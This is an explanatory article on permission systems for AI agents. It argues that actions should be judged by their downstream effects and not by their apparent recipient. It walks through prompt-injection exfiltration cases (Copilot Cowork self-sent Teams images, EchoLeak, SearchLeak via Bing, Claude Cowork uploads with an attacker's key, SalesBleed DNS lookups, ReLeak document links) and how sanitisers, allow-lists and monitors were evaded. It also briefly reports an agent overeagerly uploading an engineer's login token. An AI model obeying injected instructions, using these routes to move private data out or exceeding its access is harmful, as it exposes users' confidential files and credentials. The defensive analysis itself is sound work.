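# Judging AI agent actions by their downstream effects rather than their apparent recipient

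## How AI agents get permission to act

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as email, files, a web browser or a sandbox for running code. It can send a message that a chatbot would only draft for the user. Agents therefore need a permission system, which is software that checks each action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Many permission systems sort actions by their stated target. For example, they treat a message to the user's own inbox as harmless and allow it, but require approval for a message to an outside address.

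That method works only if the data stays where the agent sent it. An email in the user's own inbox, like those in the case of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent, may contain an image hosted on a stranger's server. When the mail program fetches the image, the request can send the stranger private data. The user is the apparent recipient, the one the action names, but the actual recipients then include the stranger. Judging the action properly requires looking at its downstream effects, meaning what happens to the data after the action completes, but a permission system has to decide before those effects occur.

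### One tool call from request to result

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrid systems that combine AI models with ordinary software. The split between the two explains where permission applies. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or send an email itself. When a task requires such a step, the model emits a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular arguments, and other software carries it out. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes this cycle in its documentation page *How tool use works*.

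Suppose a user asks her agent to find last month's supplier invoices in her email and send her a summary. The application passes the model her request and a list of available tools with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a call to the email search tool and some search terms. The application runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation, including the emails, back to the model, which replies with a call to the tool for sending email, with the user's address as the recipient and the summary as the body. The application sends the message and adds a confirmation to the conversation. The cycle normally ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another call.

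The permission check belongs between the model's proposal of a tool call and the application's execution of it. The permission system then has the tool's name, its arguments and as much of the conversation as its designers let it use. The recipient is one of the arguments, which is largely why it is such a convenient test. A blocked call need not stop the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model receives the refusal and a reason, much as it would receive a search result, and the agent usually finds another route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system refers the matter to the user, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

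Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers, and the application usually sees calls to them only after the result is in. Developers can inspect each call before it runs if their application runs the tool itself. For tools that Anthropic runs, the developer's main decision is whether to enable them.

Kim and colleagues separate retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Claude Code relies on a similar distinction when it lets file reads and text searches run without further review. But it sends web fetches for closer review, along with shell commands and calls to outside services, because fetching a web page, though also retrieval, sends a request to someone else's computer.

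The Model Context Protocol specification, a standard for connecting tools to language models, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also advises applications to ask users to confirm sensitive operations and to show them a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. These are recommendations, and each application decides what form the interaction takes. In the invoice example, the inputs would be the user's own address and the text of the summary. If the text included a link to a remote image, she would have to notice it and know how her mail program handles such links to spot a possible leak.

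### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

The search in the invoice example brought other people's writing into the conversation. Anyone who knows the user's email address can put text in her inbox, including text addressed to the agent. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

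Older software had a comparable flaw called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name or a date, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a query is data, so the database can never treat that part as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including the user's request, the developer's instructions and a stranger's email.

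Developers label passages in a model's input by source, such as the user or a tool, and train models to give the user's passages priority. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection, and advises designers to limit what a misled agent can do.

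How often the attacks work depends on the model and on how much the attacker knows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most from 2025. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

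Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not a forecast of real incidents, because participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The low rates are still a concern. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the contest, and an attacker who can send a thousand emails can succeed even if most of them fail.

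Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With automatic permission checks switched on, no attempt succeeded against three recent Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the corresponding mode of the coding agent Codex. Without such checks, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. However, Anthropic commissioned the test, and its designers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks tuned against the newer models may succeed more often. Anthropic has also called a later model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

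OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of plausible deception that con artists use on office staff. A filter that looks for suspicious commands will tend to miss a message that reads like routine business. OpenAI responds by designing systems that limit the damage when some of the deception works.

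An agent can also expose data with no attacker involved. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster in an overeager attempt to finish a task. A permission system has to handle both attacks and the agent's own mistakes, which may look alike at the moment of the tool call.

### Three conditions for data theft

Exfiltration is the movement of private data to a party not entitled to it. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, later set out when an agent is open to this kind of theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

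- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry the data off.

The theft requires all three: private data to steal, untrusted content through which the attacker can steer the agent, and an outward channel for sending the data. The invoice agent has all three through email alone, since the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send messages. Willison gives another example from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A tool that connected agents to the site could read both private code and public issue reports, which anyone can file. It could also open pull requests, or proposed code changes, which could carry the private material out.

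The test is useful because nobody has to recognise an attack. If an agent lacks any one of the capabilities, this form of theft fails, whatever the attacker writes. Willison notes that when researchers reported such flaws in commercial products, the vendors usually fixed them by closing the outward channel. Users who combine tools from different suppliers have no single vendor to do this for them, and Willison advises them to avoid combining all the capabilities.

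The test is a rather blunt guide to individual decisions. It describes everything an agent can do, and many people want an agent that reads email, browses the web and sends messages. A permission system that rules on a single call must determine whether that call, with the data it contains, would let data out. The ways data can get out are hard to list. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, whether it contacts another program, loads an image or shows the user a link to click.

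### How a web address carries data out

A web address identifies a server, but it can also contain other text, such as the words somebody typed into a search box. The browser sends the address to the server when it requests the page, and servers commonly log the addresses requested. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how this can leak data. An injected instruction can lead an agent to compose an address on the attacker's server that includes private data. Any request for that address then sends the data to the server, where the attacker can read it in the log, even if the page is blank.

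The request can happen even if the agent doesn't open the link and the user doesn't click it. An email or web page with a remote image usually contains only the image's address, and the program that displays the message or page requests the image from the host. Chat applications do something similar with links. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, describes how Slack and Discord fetch any address that appears in a conversation to show a title and a preview image. The security company PromptArmor points out that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click, so the data can leave as soon as the agent's reply appears. Some applications let developers prevent this, and programs that post to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages.

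The image request is hard for a permission system to assess because a mail or chat program makes it, possibly hours after the agent has finished, and the agent's own record contains only a message to its user. If the program displayed the same message as plain text without fetching anything, no data would be exposed by this route. Kim and colleagues list the user interface among the design choices that affect an agent's security, ranking text-only display as the least exposed and image previews as more exposed. The risk of a tool call therefore depends partly on software that is not specified in the call.

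### Why systems do not ask about every action

An agent can ask the user for permission before each action, as Claude Code originally did by default before it ran a command or changed a file. But after enough prompts, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. By August 2026, users were accepting 97% of prompts. Some switch the prompts off entirely. OpenAI raises the same concern about warnings on links, where frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking. A prompt may still help when it is rare and concerns something the user can judge, but it is less likely to help when users see dozens or hundreds a day, most of them about routine commands.

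Companies have begun to let software make routine decisions about which agent actions to approve. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude applications. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

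Designers have three main ways to automate permission decisions. Fixed rules allow or block a call based on its tool, destination or content, often with an allow-list of tools, sites or recipients that need no further check. Taint tracking labels data by origin or secrecy and applies the same label to anything the agent derives from it. The system uses these labels to control which data can pass from a source, where data enters the system, to a sink, where it can leave or do harm. A model judge is a language model or trained classifier that rates the risk of a proposed action before it runs.

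A single product can use more than one of these methods. According to Anthropic, Claude Code immediately approves many tool calls based on an allow-list and the user's own rules, also approves edits to files inside the current project, and uses a model to decide whether to allow the rest.

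## The apparent recipient and the parties an action actually reaches

In the invoice example, the agent addressed its summary to the user's own inbox, so she was the apparent recipient. The actual recipients depend on what happens downstream. A mail program may display the message, a rule may forward it, and another agent may retrieve it.

Even an ordinary email has more actual recipients than the people it is addressed to. The company that runs the mail service holds a copy, and an assistant who manages the user's inbox may read it. This isn't a leak, because these parties are entitled to the data. Exfiltration happens when the actual recipients include someone who isn't entitled to it. This can also happen when the apparent and actual recipients are the same, for instance if an agent emails a salary file to the wrong person. A permission system that checks the address might catch that mistake,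 but it is much less likely to catch exfiltration when the address is correct and the data also reaches someone else.

### The Copilot Cowork case

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent for office work that can read nearly any email or file its user can, send email, and post in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. In April 2026, while Cowork was in preview, Microsoft told users that the agent would ask for permission before "sensitive actions, like sending an email or posting a message in Teams".

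Cowork sent messages without asking for approval when the only recipient was the user. In a Microsoft forum post on 14 April, *Cowork can't send emails?*, VirginiaH1 (2026) reported that a test email to her own address had gone out, but messages to other people failed because the approval prompt never appeared. Cowork's explanation was that "self-sends appear to be auto-approved". A model's account of the software around it is weak evidence, but in May PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* confirmed the exception for both email and Teams. Users had no setting to change it.

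PromptArmor built an attack that exploited this exception. It began with a skill, a file of instructions Cowork follows to do a particular task. People often find skills online and add them to their accounts. PromptArmor's skill file had 81 lines, five of which contained an indirect prompt injection.

The user asked Cowork to review what she had worked on that week, and Cowork loaded the skill. Following the hidden instructions, it obtained pre-authenticated links that let anyone who opened them download her files. It then sent her a Teams message with images hosted on the attacker's server and included the links in the image addresses. When she opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the server. The attacker could then download files containing personal and financial data.

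When the tool call completed, the data had gone only to the user's own Teams account. It reached the attacker later, when the user read the message. The message did not need to contain any of the files' contents, so a permission system that searched it for account numbers or names might have found only web addresses.

The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials, regardless of how the user worded her request. At first, Cowork chose automatically between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. PromptArmor then selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two, and the same injection worked again. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly for the user's recent work and so exposed more of it, including every document from that week's earlier Cowork sessions.

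Five trials are too few for a precise success rate. An attack that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty. The result also can't be compared with the rates below 10% in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, because those rates include every failed attempt, while PromptArmor repeated one finished attack. Newer models may well resist this injection, but the approval exception and the loading of remote images are part of Microsoft's software, so a better model would not remove them.

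The user had little chance of noticing. She could expand a record of the finished task and see that Cowork had sent a Teams message, but clicking on that step did not show the message's contents. She had to open the message in Teams to read it, and opening it released the links.

Scheduled tasks make the problem worse. Cowork can run a prompt at regular intervals, and a weekly review is a natural thing to automate. PromptArmor warns that an injection could then take effect repeatedly with nobody present to stop it. According to Microsoft's support page *Get started with Cowork*, updated in August 2026, Cowork may ask for the approvals a recurring task needs when the user sets it up. She would then be approving messages the agent has not yet written, so she could judge who will receive them but not what they will contain.

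Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly to this finding. PromptArmor described it as a risk in the product's design, not a specific bug, and published it to warn users. Microsoft released Cowork to Microsoft 365 Copilot customers worldwide on 16 June, according to Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes*. That month, Microsoft still promised in both *Copilot Cowork common questions* and *Get started with Cowork* that Cowork would ask for approval before sending an email or posting in Teams. By August, Microsoft had reworded the support page to say that approval applied to "actions involving other people, such as sending emails or messages".

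The new wording is consistent with an exception for messages to oneself, but Microsoft gave no reason for the change, and it is unclear whether Cowork still behaves as it did in May. On 19 August, Microsoft confirmed that it had fixed a different flaw, which the security company PromptArmor reported in June and describes in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. That flaw let malicious code get around the network limits on Cowork's sandbox and did not involve self-addressed messages.

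### The argument for judging by effects

Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a short comment on PromptArmor's report, wrote that the biggest challenge in designing agents is still to keep attackers from using them to exfiltrate data. The case supports a more specific argument about permission systems:

1. Approval exists, at least in part, to keep data from parties who are not entitled to it.
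2. Who gets the data depends partly on what happens after the action.
3. The recipient field does not settle what happens after the action.
4. Therefore the recipient field alone cannot settle whether an action is safe to run without approval.

One could object that approval mostly serves other purposes, such as letting the user fix a badly worded email, stop a payment or save a file from deletion. If those were its only purposes, an exception for self-addressed messages would make sense, since sending oneself a message spends no money and embarrasses nobody.

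But the argument only needs confidentiality to be one of the purposes of approval, and Microsoft treats it as one. Microsoft's *Application card*, which describes Cowork's design and safeguards, calls approval the agent's "primary safety mechanism" and presents it as a guarantee against irreversible actions without consent. Disclosure is among the least reversible actions in office work, because nobody can recall a file that a stranger has downloaded. Microsoft's August list also requires approval before Cowork submits personal information to external websites. In PromptArmor's test, links to files with personal information ended up on an external web server. Judged by its recipient, Cowork's message involved nobody but the user, yet its effect was very close to that of an action for which Microsoft requires approval.

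Later events help determine who gets the data. The same message can leak data in a mail program that loads remote images and stay private in one that does not. Because the recipient field is identical in both cases, a permission system that checks only that field cannot distinguish them.

### How good a signal the recipient is

A designer could accept all of this and still want to rely on the recipient in practice. The recipient is easy to check and probably a good guide most of the time, since most of the messages people ask agents to send them are briefings and reminders that contact nobody else. Checking it also catches mistakes. Microsoft's evaluation of Cowork tested whether the agent used the correct recipients and whether an attacker could get it to email unintended ones. Those tests make sense because the address usually indicates where data goes.

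However, a message's address is much better evidence that an outsider will get the data than that no outsider will. A message sent to an outside address will almost certainly reach an outsider, while one sent to the user's own address will reach her but may also reach others.

A system that exempts self-addressed messages from review could be right about nearly every message users request and still miss nearly every attack that uses the exemption. People who ask for a morning briefing are not trying to get around the permission system, but an attacker is, and will look for actions that run without review. The exemption makes self-addressed messages an attractive way to move data out.

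The obvious remedy is to require approval for self-addressed messages too, but that would add to approval fatigue. Microsoft's example of a scheduled prompt is a daily briefing at 9 a.m., which the user would then have to approve every morning. Cowork already lets users reduce the number of approval requests by choosing "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation, or "Approve All" when several requests are waiting. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) advises organisations to prohibit "Don't ask again" for actions such as sending email, so that each action gets its own request. That preserves the check but gives people more requests to read.

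Even an approval prompt might not have exposed the attack. Cowork's dialog shows a preview of the message, and the user sees the technical details only if she asks. She might well have seen a normal summary of her week, addressed to herself, and approved it.

Fatigue is a good reason not to ask about every self-addressed message, but the argument does not require asking about all of them. A permission system could automatically approve plain-text messages to the user and ask only when a message would contact an outside server. Or the designers could stop the chat program from loading remote images in an agent's messages, which would remove this effect and the need to ask about it.

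Microsoft is developing a setting for Copilot Studio, its software for building agents, that would let an agent's builder require approval for a particular tool, such as one that sends email, according to a roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026). The setting applies to the whole tool, so it would cover self-addressed messages but also interrupt the harmless ones.

### Where downstream effects end

A more basic objection is that downstream effects can continue indefinitely. The user might forward her invoice summary to an accountant next year, and a thief might then steal the accountant's laptop. If everyone who ever gets the data counts as an actual recipient, anyone could be a recipient, and a permission system could never approve any message.

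The usual reply is that steps software takes automatically differ from steps a person later chooses. When the user forwards the summary, she can see the text and is responsible for the decision to send it. Teams loads an image without anyone deciding to share anything. On this view, a permission system should account for what software will do with the data and leave later human choices to the people who make them.

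This reply is mostly right, but it draws the line between automatic and chosen steps in slightly the wrong place. In PromptArmor's test, the user chose to open a message but had no idea that doing so would send links to a stranger. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three related methods, together called ReLeak, that need no action from the victim. It would be odd to hold the permission system responsible for a leak that needs no click but excuse it when the victim has to open her own messages.

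A better test is whether a person who is entitled to share the data knowingly decides to share it. Forwarding a summary to an accountant passes this test, but opening a message or clicking a link without noticing that its address contains private data does not. A permission system should therefore count every effect that can occur before somebody makes such a decision.

The test also helps with rules people set up in advance. Suppose the user set her mail program years ago to copy everything to a second account, which a former colleague can still read. She chose the rule, but she is unlikely to think of it when the agent emails her. Nobody will make another decision before the copy goes out, so the colleague should count as an actual recipient of the agent's message.

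Microsoft already looks ahead in this way when an agent creates such a rule. According to its April documentation, Cowork shows a detailed approval card explaining exactly what an Outlook mail rule will do before setting it up. Creating a rule does not send anyone a message at the time, so the main reason to ask for approval is what the rule will do later.

The test reduces the number of effects a permission system has to consider, but two difficulties remain. A system that considers effects only up to the next human decision would miss cases where a person knowingly shares data because someone has deceived her about who is asking for it. The system may also be unable to predict all the automatic effects, a limit that access-control researchers have studied.

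### Drafts, calendars, public comments and searches

Self-addressed messages are a fairly clear case, because the attacker had no right to the data. Other common actions are harder to classify.

A saved draft is available to whoever can open the place where the agent saved it, but it has not reached the person it is addressed to. Those with access can include an intruder, even when the place belongs to the user. Heil (2026), in *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions*, described a demonstration by the security company Altered Security in which Cowork saved private details from a fictional executive's personal email in a file on her own OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. An intruder who already had access to her OneDrive read the file there. According to Heil, the agent's reasoning treated the step as acceptable because the data went only to the user's own storage.

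The permission system could hardly have detected the intruder, but it could have checked whether the agent was copying data from a personal mailbox to a work account, where different people might have access. The intruder never touched the mailbox directly, so saving the file exposed the data. Judging the save by its effects would mean comparing who could read the data before and after it, even though the user owns both the mailbox and the work account.

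A saved file can also do harm without any new person reading it. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, reported that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot alter a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file. The next document Copilot produced from that file could also be affected. Because the harm is a false report rather than a leak, a list of actual recipients would not reveal it. To catch it, a permission system would have to track what later agents do with the file.

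The recipients of a shared calendar entry are easier to identify. Suppose the agent adds a medical appointment to the user's calendar, which she shares with her department. The apparent recipient is her own calendar, but the entry actually reaches her colleagues. A permission system can identify them without prediction by checking who has access before the agent adds the entry. That check won't identify people who join the department later and see the old entries. PromptArmor's guide lists creating and editing calendar invitations among the ways data could leave Cowork, so a permission system should not treat a calendar as private just because it belongs to the user.

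Ownership is even more misleading when an agent posts a comment in the user's own public code repository. The user controls the repository, but anyone on the internet can read it. The disclosure is complete as soon as the comment appears, so it hardly counts as a downstream effect. The permission system only has to check whether the repository is public.

However, she may want the public to read the comment. A comment explaining how to fix a bug is meant for everyone who uses the code, but if the agent includes a password in the explanation, nobody outside her team should see that comment. Both comments have the same apparent and actual recipients, so the permission system has to check which data those people are entitled to see, as well as who they are.

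A search company receives every word of a search query, which can be easy to overlook because people think of searching as a way to get information. If an agent working on a confidential merger searches for both companies' names together, it tells the search company something about the deal. Because this discloses information to the apparent recipient itself, a permission system could recognise the problem from the query and its destination without predicting later effects.

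Data sent to a search service can also go on to other parties. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) describes SearchLeak, a flaw that exposed authentication codes and company files through Microsoft's search engine. A permission system that trusted Bing because Microsoft runs it would have identified the service correctly but missed where the data could end up.

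## How rendering, forwarding and later retrieval expose data

A permission system that counts every effect up to the next informed human decision needs some idea of what those effects are. In published incidents, data has reached outsiders after an agent's action by three main routes:

- Rendering: a program displays what the agent wrote and contacts another server to do so.
- Forwarding: a service that receives the data passes it on, or stores it where someone else can get it.
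- Retrieval: software or an agent later reads something that an agent stored, and data gets out as a result.

Attacks often combine these routes, but it helps to separate them because each step is carried out by different software, controlled by different companies. The delay also varies, since rendering usually happens as soon as the user sees the agent's answer, while retrieval can happen after the conversation has ended.

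### Rendering

The best-known early case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's email and office programs. Aim Labs published it on 11 June 2025 and described it as the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product, meaning the victim did not have to open or click anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a single email was enough to start the attack.

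Copilot answers questions by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the user's email and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. In the EchoLeak attack, an attacker's email contained hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question and the search returned that email, the model followed the instructions and put private data into a web address in its answer. As the browser displayed the answer, it requested an image from that address, sending the data out with the request.

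Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the technique an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an outsider leads the model to use data that the outsider has no right to see. Ravia warned that other chatbots and agents that search documents in this way might have the same weakness. Willison, commenting on the findings under the same title, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

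In EchoLeak, Copilot searched the user's own mail and answered her question without sending a message to anyone. The harmful text was in the answer, and the apparent recipient was the user herself. A permission system that checks only tool calls would have had only the search to approve. An agent's answers can therefore have downstream effects, and a system that checks messages but not answers does not protect against this kind of leak.

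Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by the time the details became public. Microsoft also said that no attacker had used the flaw to access sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

Link previews in Slack and Discord, which Willison and PromptArmor described in 2024, also expose data through rendering. If an agent posts a message to its own user in Slack, the message is addressed to her, but Slack's software requests the link to build the preview, and that request exposes the data. The request comes from Slack's servers, not her computer, so an employer monitoring its own network would not see it.

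Previews can also bring an attacker's instructions into the model's input. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied agents that automatically fetch a page when its address comes up in conversation and add its title, description and text to that input. Web pages don't normally display the description, so someone who mentions an article may never see the description that the model receives.

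Researchers at eBay built an agent on their own computers, along with one server to host malicious pages and another to record any data it received. The user always asked the agent to summarise the page. The researchers put private data directly in the model's input and hid instructions in the page telling the agent to send that data to the recording server. In 480 runs, the attack succeeded about 89% of the time. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks because the agent usually produced a harmless summary.

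The success rate is weak evidence about commercial agents, because Lan and colleagues used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, with minimal instructions and no permission checks. Attacks succeeded far less often against the larger models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The 95% figure is also less surprising than it looks, because the agent sent the stolen data in a web request, which a check that read only the summary could not detect. A permission system that examined the request before it ran would at least have had access to the address and the data.

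Even with stronger agents, a correct and harmless answer is no evidence that the agent did nothing else. Lan and colleagues recommend judging an agent's safety by the network traffic it produces as well as by its text. But a system that checks only the first address in that traffic can still miss where a request ends up. Their malicious pages could redirect the agent up to three times, so the address in a tool call was not always the request's final destination.

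### Forwarding

Forwarding resembles a redirect, except that a service the agent is permitted to use does the passing on.

SearchLeak, which the data security company Varonis made public in June 2026, affected the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which searches a company's email, calendars and files. The attack started with a link to Microsoft's own website that included a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). A victim who clicked the link gave Copilot the attacker's instructions as if she had typed them herself, so a permission system that trusts the user's words over everyone else's would have trusted them.

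Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer that included an image. The image's address contained what Copilot had found, which in Taler's demonstration was the subject line of an email. Subject lines can be sensitive because they often include one-time login codes. The same method could reach anything in the company's mail, calendars and files that the victim had permission to see.

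Microsoft had two safeguards that should have stopped the image from loading. One was a sanitiser, which turned any page code in Copilot's answer into plain text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. Copilot shows its answer as it writes, so the browser had already requested the image by then.

The other safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images. The list included Bing but not the attacker's server. When someone searches Bing with an image, Bing's servers fetch the image from whatever address they receive. The victim's browser sent the request to Bing, as the policy allowed. Bing's servers, which the policy did not cover, then contacted the attacker's server and passed on the private data contained in the address.

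Both safeguards worked as designed but missed the leak. The policy checked only the next destination, and the sanitiser checked the right text too late. Taler concludes that sanitising has to happen as the page displays the text, and that any permitted site that fetches addresses on a user's behalf could be used to send data out. The second lesson applies well beyond Copilot, since translation services, link checkers and preview generators all fetch addresses for their users.

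Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and gave it its highest severity rating, critical. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists the flaw as "Not Exploited" and scores it 7.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, with no action required from the victim. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which gives the record as of 4 June, lists a score of 6.5, with some action required from the victim. Taler's account fits the lower score better because the victim had to click a link, though clicking it was not an informed decision to share her email.

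In the next case, the data went to the wrong customer of the right company. In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that is unrelated to Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use Anthropic's agent to steal documents.

In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a skill that contained a hidden injection. When she asked Cowork to analyse the files, it followed the injection and, without ever asking for approval, uploaded one of them, a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

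Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that blocks connections to nearly every outside site but allows them to Anthropic. The upload went to Anthropic's file service, which uses a key, a kind of password, to decide which customer's account a file belongs to. The injection supplied the attacker's key, so the service put the file in the attacker's account.

The data did not move on to another server, so this is forwarding only in a loose sense, but a permitted service still gave an outsider access to it. To foresee the SearchLeak leak, a permission system would have needed to know how Bing handles images. In the Claude Cowork case, the agent's own command included the attacker's key, so a system could have recognised the problem before the upload by comparing that key with the user's.

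PromptArmor ran its main demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, also sent customer records to an attacker's account in a test that hid the instructions in a technical guide. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests show that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report but had not fixed the problem when Cowork came out. Anthropic advised users not to give the agent access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect this of non-programmers. To catch the attack, a user would have had to notice that a command to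 upload a file to Anthropic contained somebody else's key.

SalesBleed shows how data can leave without any request for a web page. It affected Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents that work with a company's sales and customer records. Zenity Labs, a security research group, published its findings on 24 September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack began with a public web form for enquiries from potential customers. Whatever a stranger types into the form goes into the company's records. When an agent later processed the record during its normal work, it followed instructions hidden there and collected company names and the sizes of pending deals.

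Salesforce had a control named Trusted URLs that was meant to remove links to unapproved sites from an agent's output. The attack avoided it by using the domain name system, which translates site names into numerical addresses. A computer has to look up a site's address before contacting it, and the lookup can pass through several servers before it reaches the one responsible for that name, which the domain's owner controls. If the name contains private data, the owner receives that data in the lookup, even if no one visits the site.

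The route is hard to anticipate from the tool call because most people would not think of a lookup as sending a message, and the servers that pass it along are doing ordinary work. The last server in the chain belonged to the attacker, and neither the agent's user nor the company that owned the records chose it.

Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August by closing the gap in Trusted URLs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes ForcedLeak, an earlier flaw from 2025 in the same product that also let attackers steal customer records through hidden instructions. Salesforce responded to that flaw by enforcing Trusted URLs and regaining control of an expired domain that attackers could have used. As the expired domain shows, a web address that was safe when a company approved it can later belong to someone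 else.

### Retrieval

Retrieval exposes data after a delay. An agent saves a file or note, which looks private at the time, and another program or session reads it later. A permission system that checks the save has to account for whatever might read the data afterwards, including software the user has never heard of.

The clearest example comes from ReLeak, a group of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Cato AI Labs published on 3 December 2026 (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). The team, formerly Aim Labs, had found EchoLeak the year before. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), describes all three attacks as developments of the same idea.

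Each attack began with an email that contained hidden instructions. The victim did not have to open it. The next time she asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot might retrieve the email along with other relevant material and follow the instructions, gathering confidential information that she had permission to see. Microsoft had defences to recognise injected instructions, and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot did not obey such direct commands. The researchers got past the defences with instructions that resembled legitimate requests. The attacks differed in how they then got the data out.

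One image-based attack followed nearly the same path as SearchLeak. Copilot put the confidential information into an image address in its answer, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server. The victim only had to use Copilot, whereas SearchLeak had required her to click a link. Varonis had described SearchLeak as fixed in June, and Cato sent Microsoft its reports between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft's changes in response to SearchLeak therefore evidently did not close every path through Bing.

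Another attack, the one that depends on later retrieval, used documents. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or to SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files. The hidden instructions led Copilot to create a document containing a link with confidential information in its address. Microsoft's background software then processed the new file and requested the link, which sent the information to the attacker even if the victim never opened the document. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation with Copilot ended, according to Antipov.

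The file's stated destination was the user's own storage or her company's. Unlike the intruder in Altered Security's demonstration, the attacker needed no access to that storage, because Microsoft's servers delivered the data. A check of the file's permissions would have found only people entitled to open it.

The delay defeats several other precautions. A monitor that watches the agent only during the conversation would have stopped before Microsoft's software followed the link. Displaying Copilot's answers as plain text would have made no difference, since the link was in the file. Asking the user for approval would have helped only if she knew that the software follows links in newly saved documents. Otherwise she would have had little reason to object, since many harmless business documents contain links.

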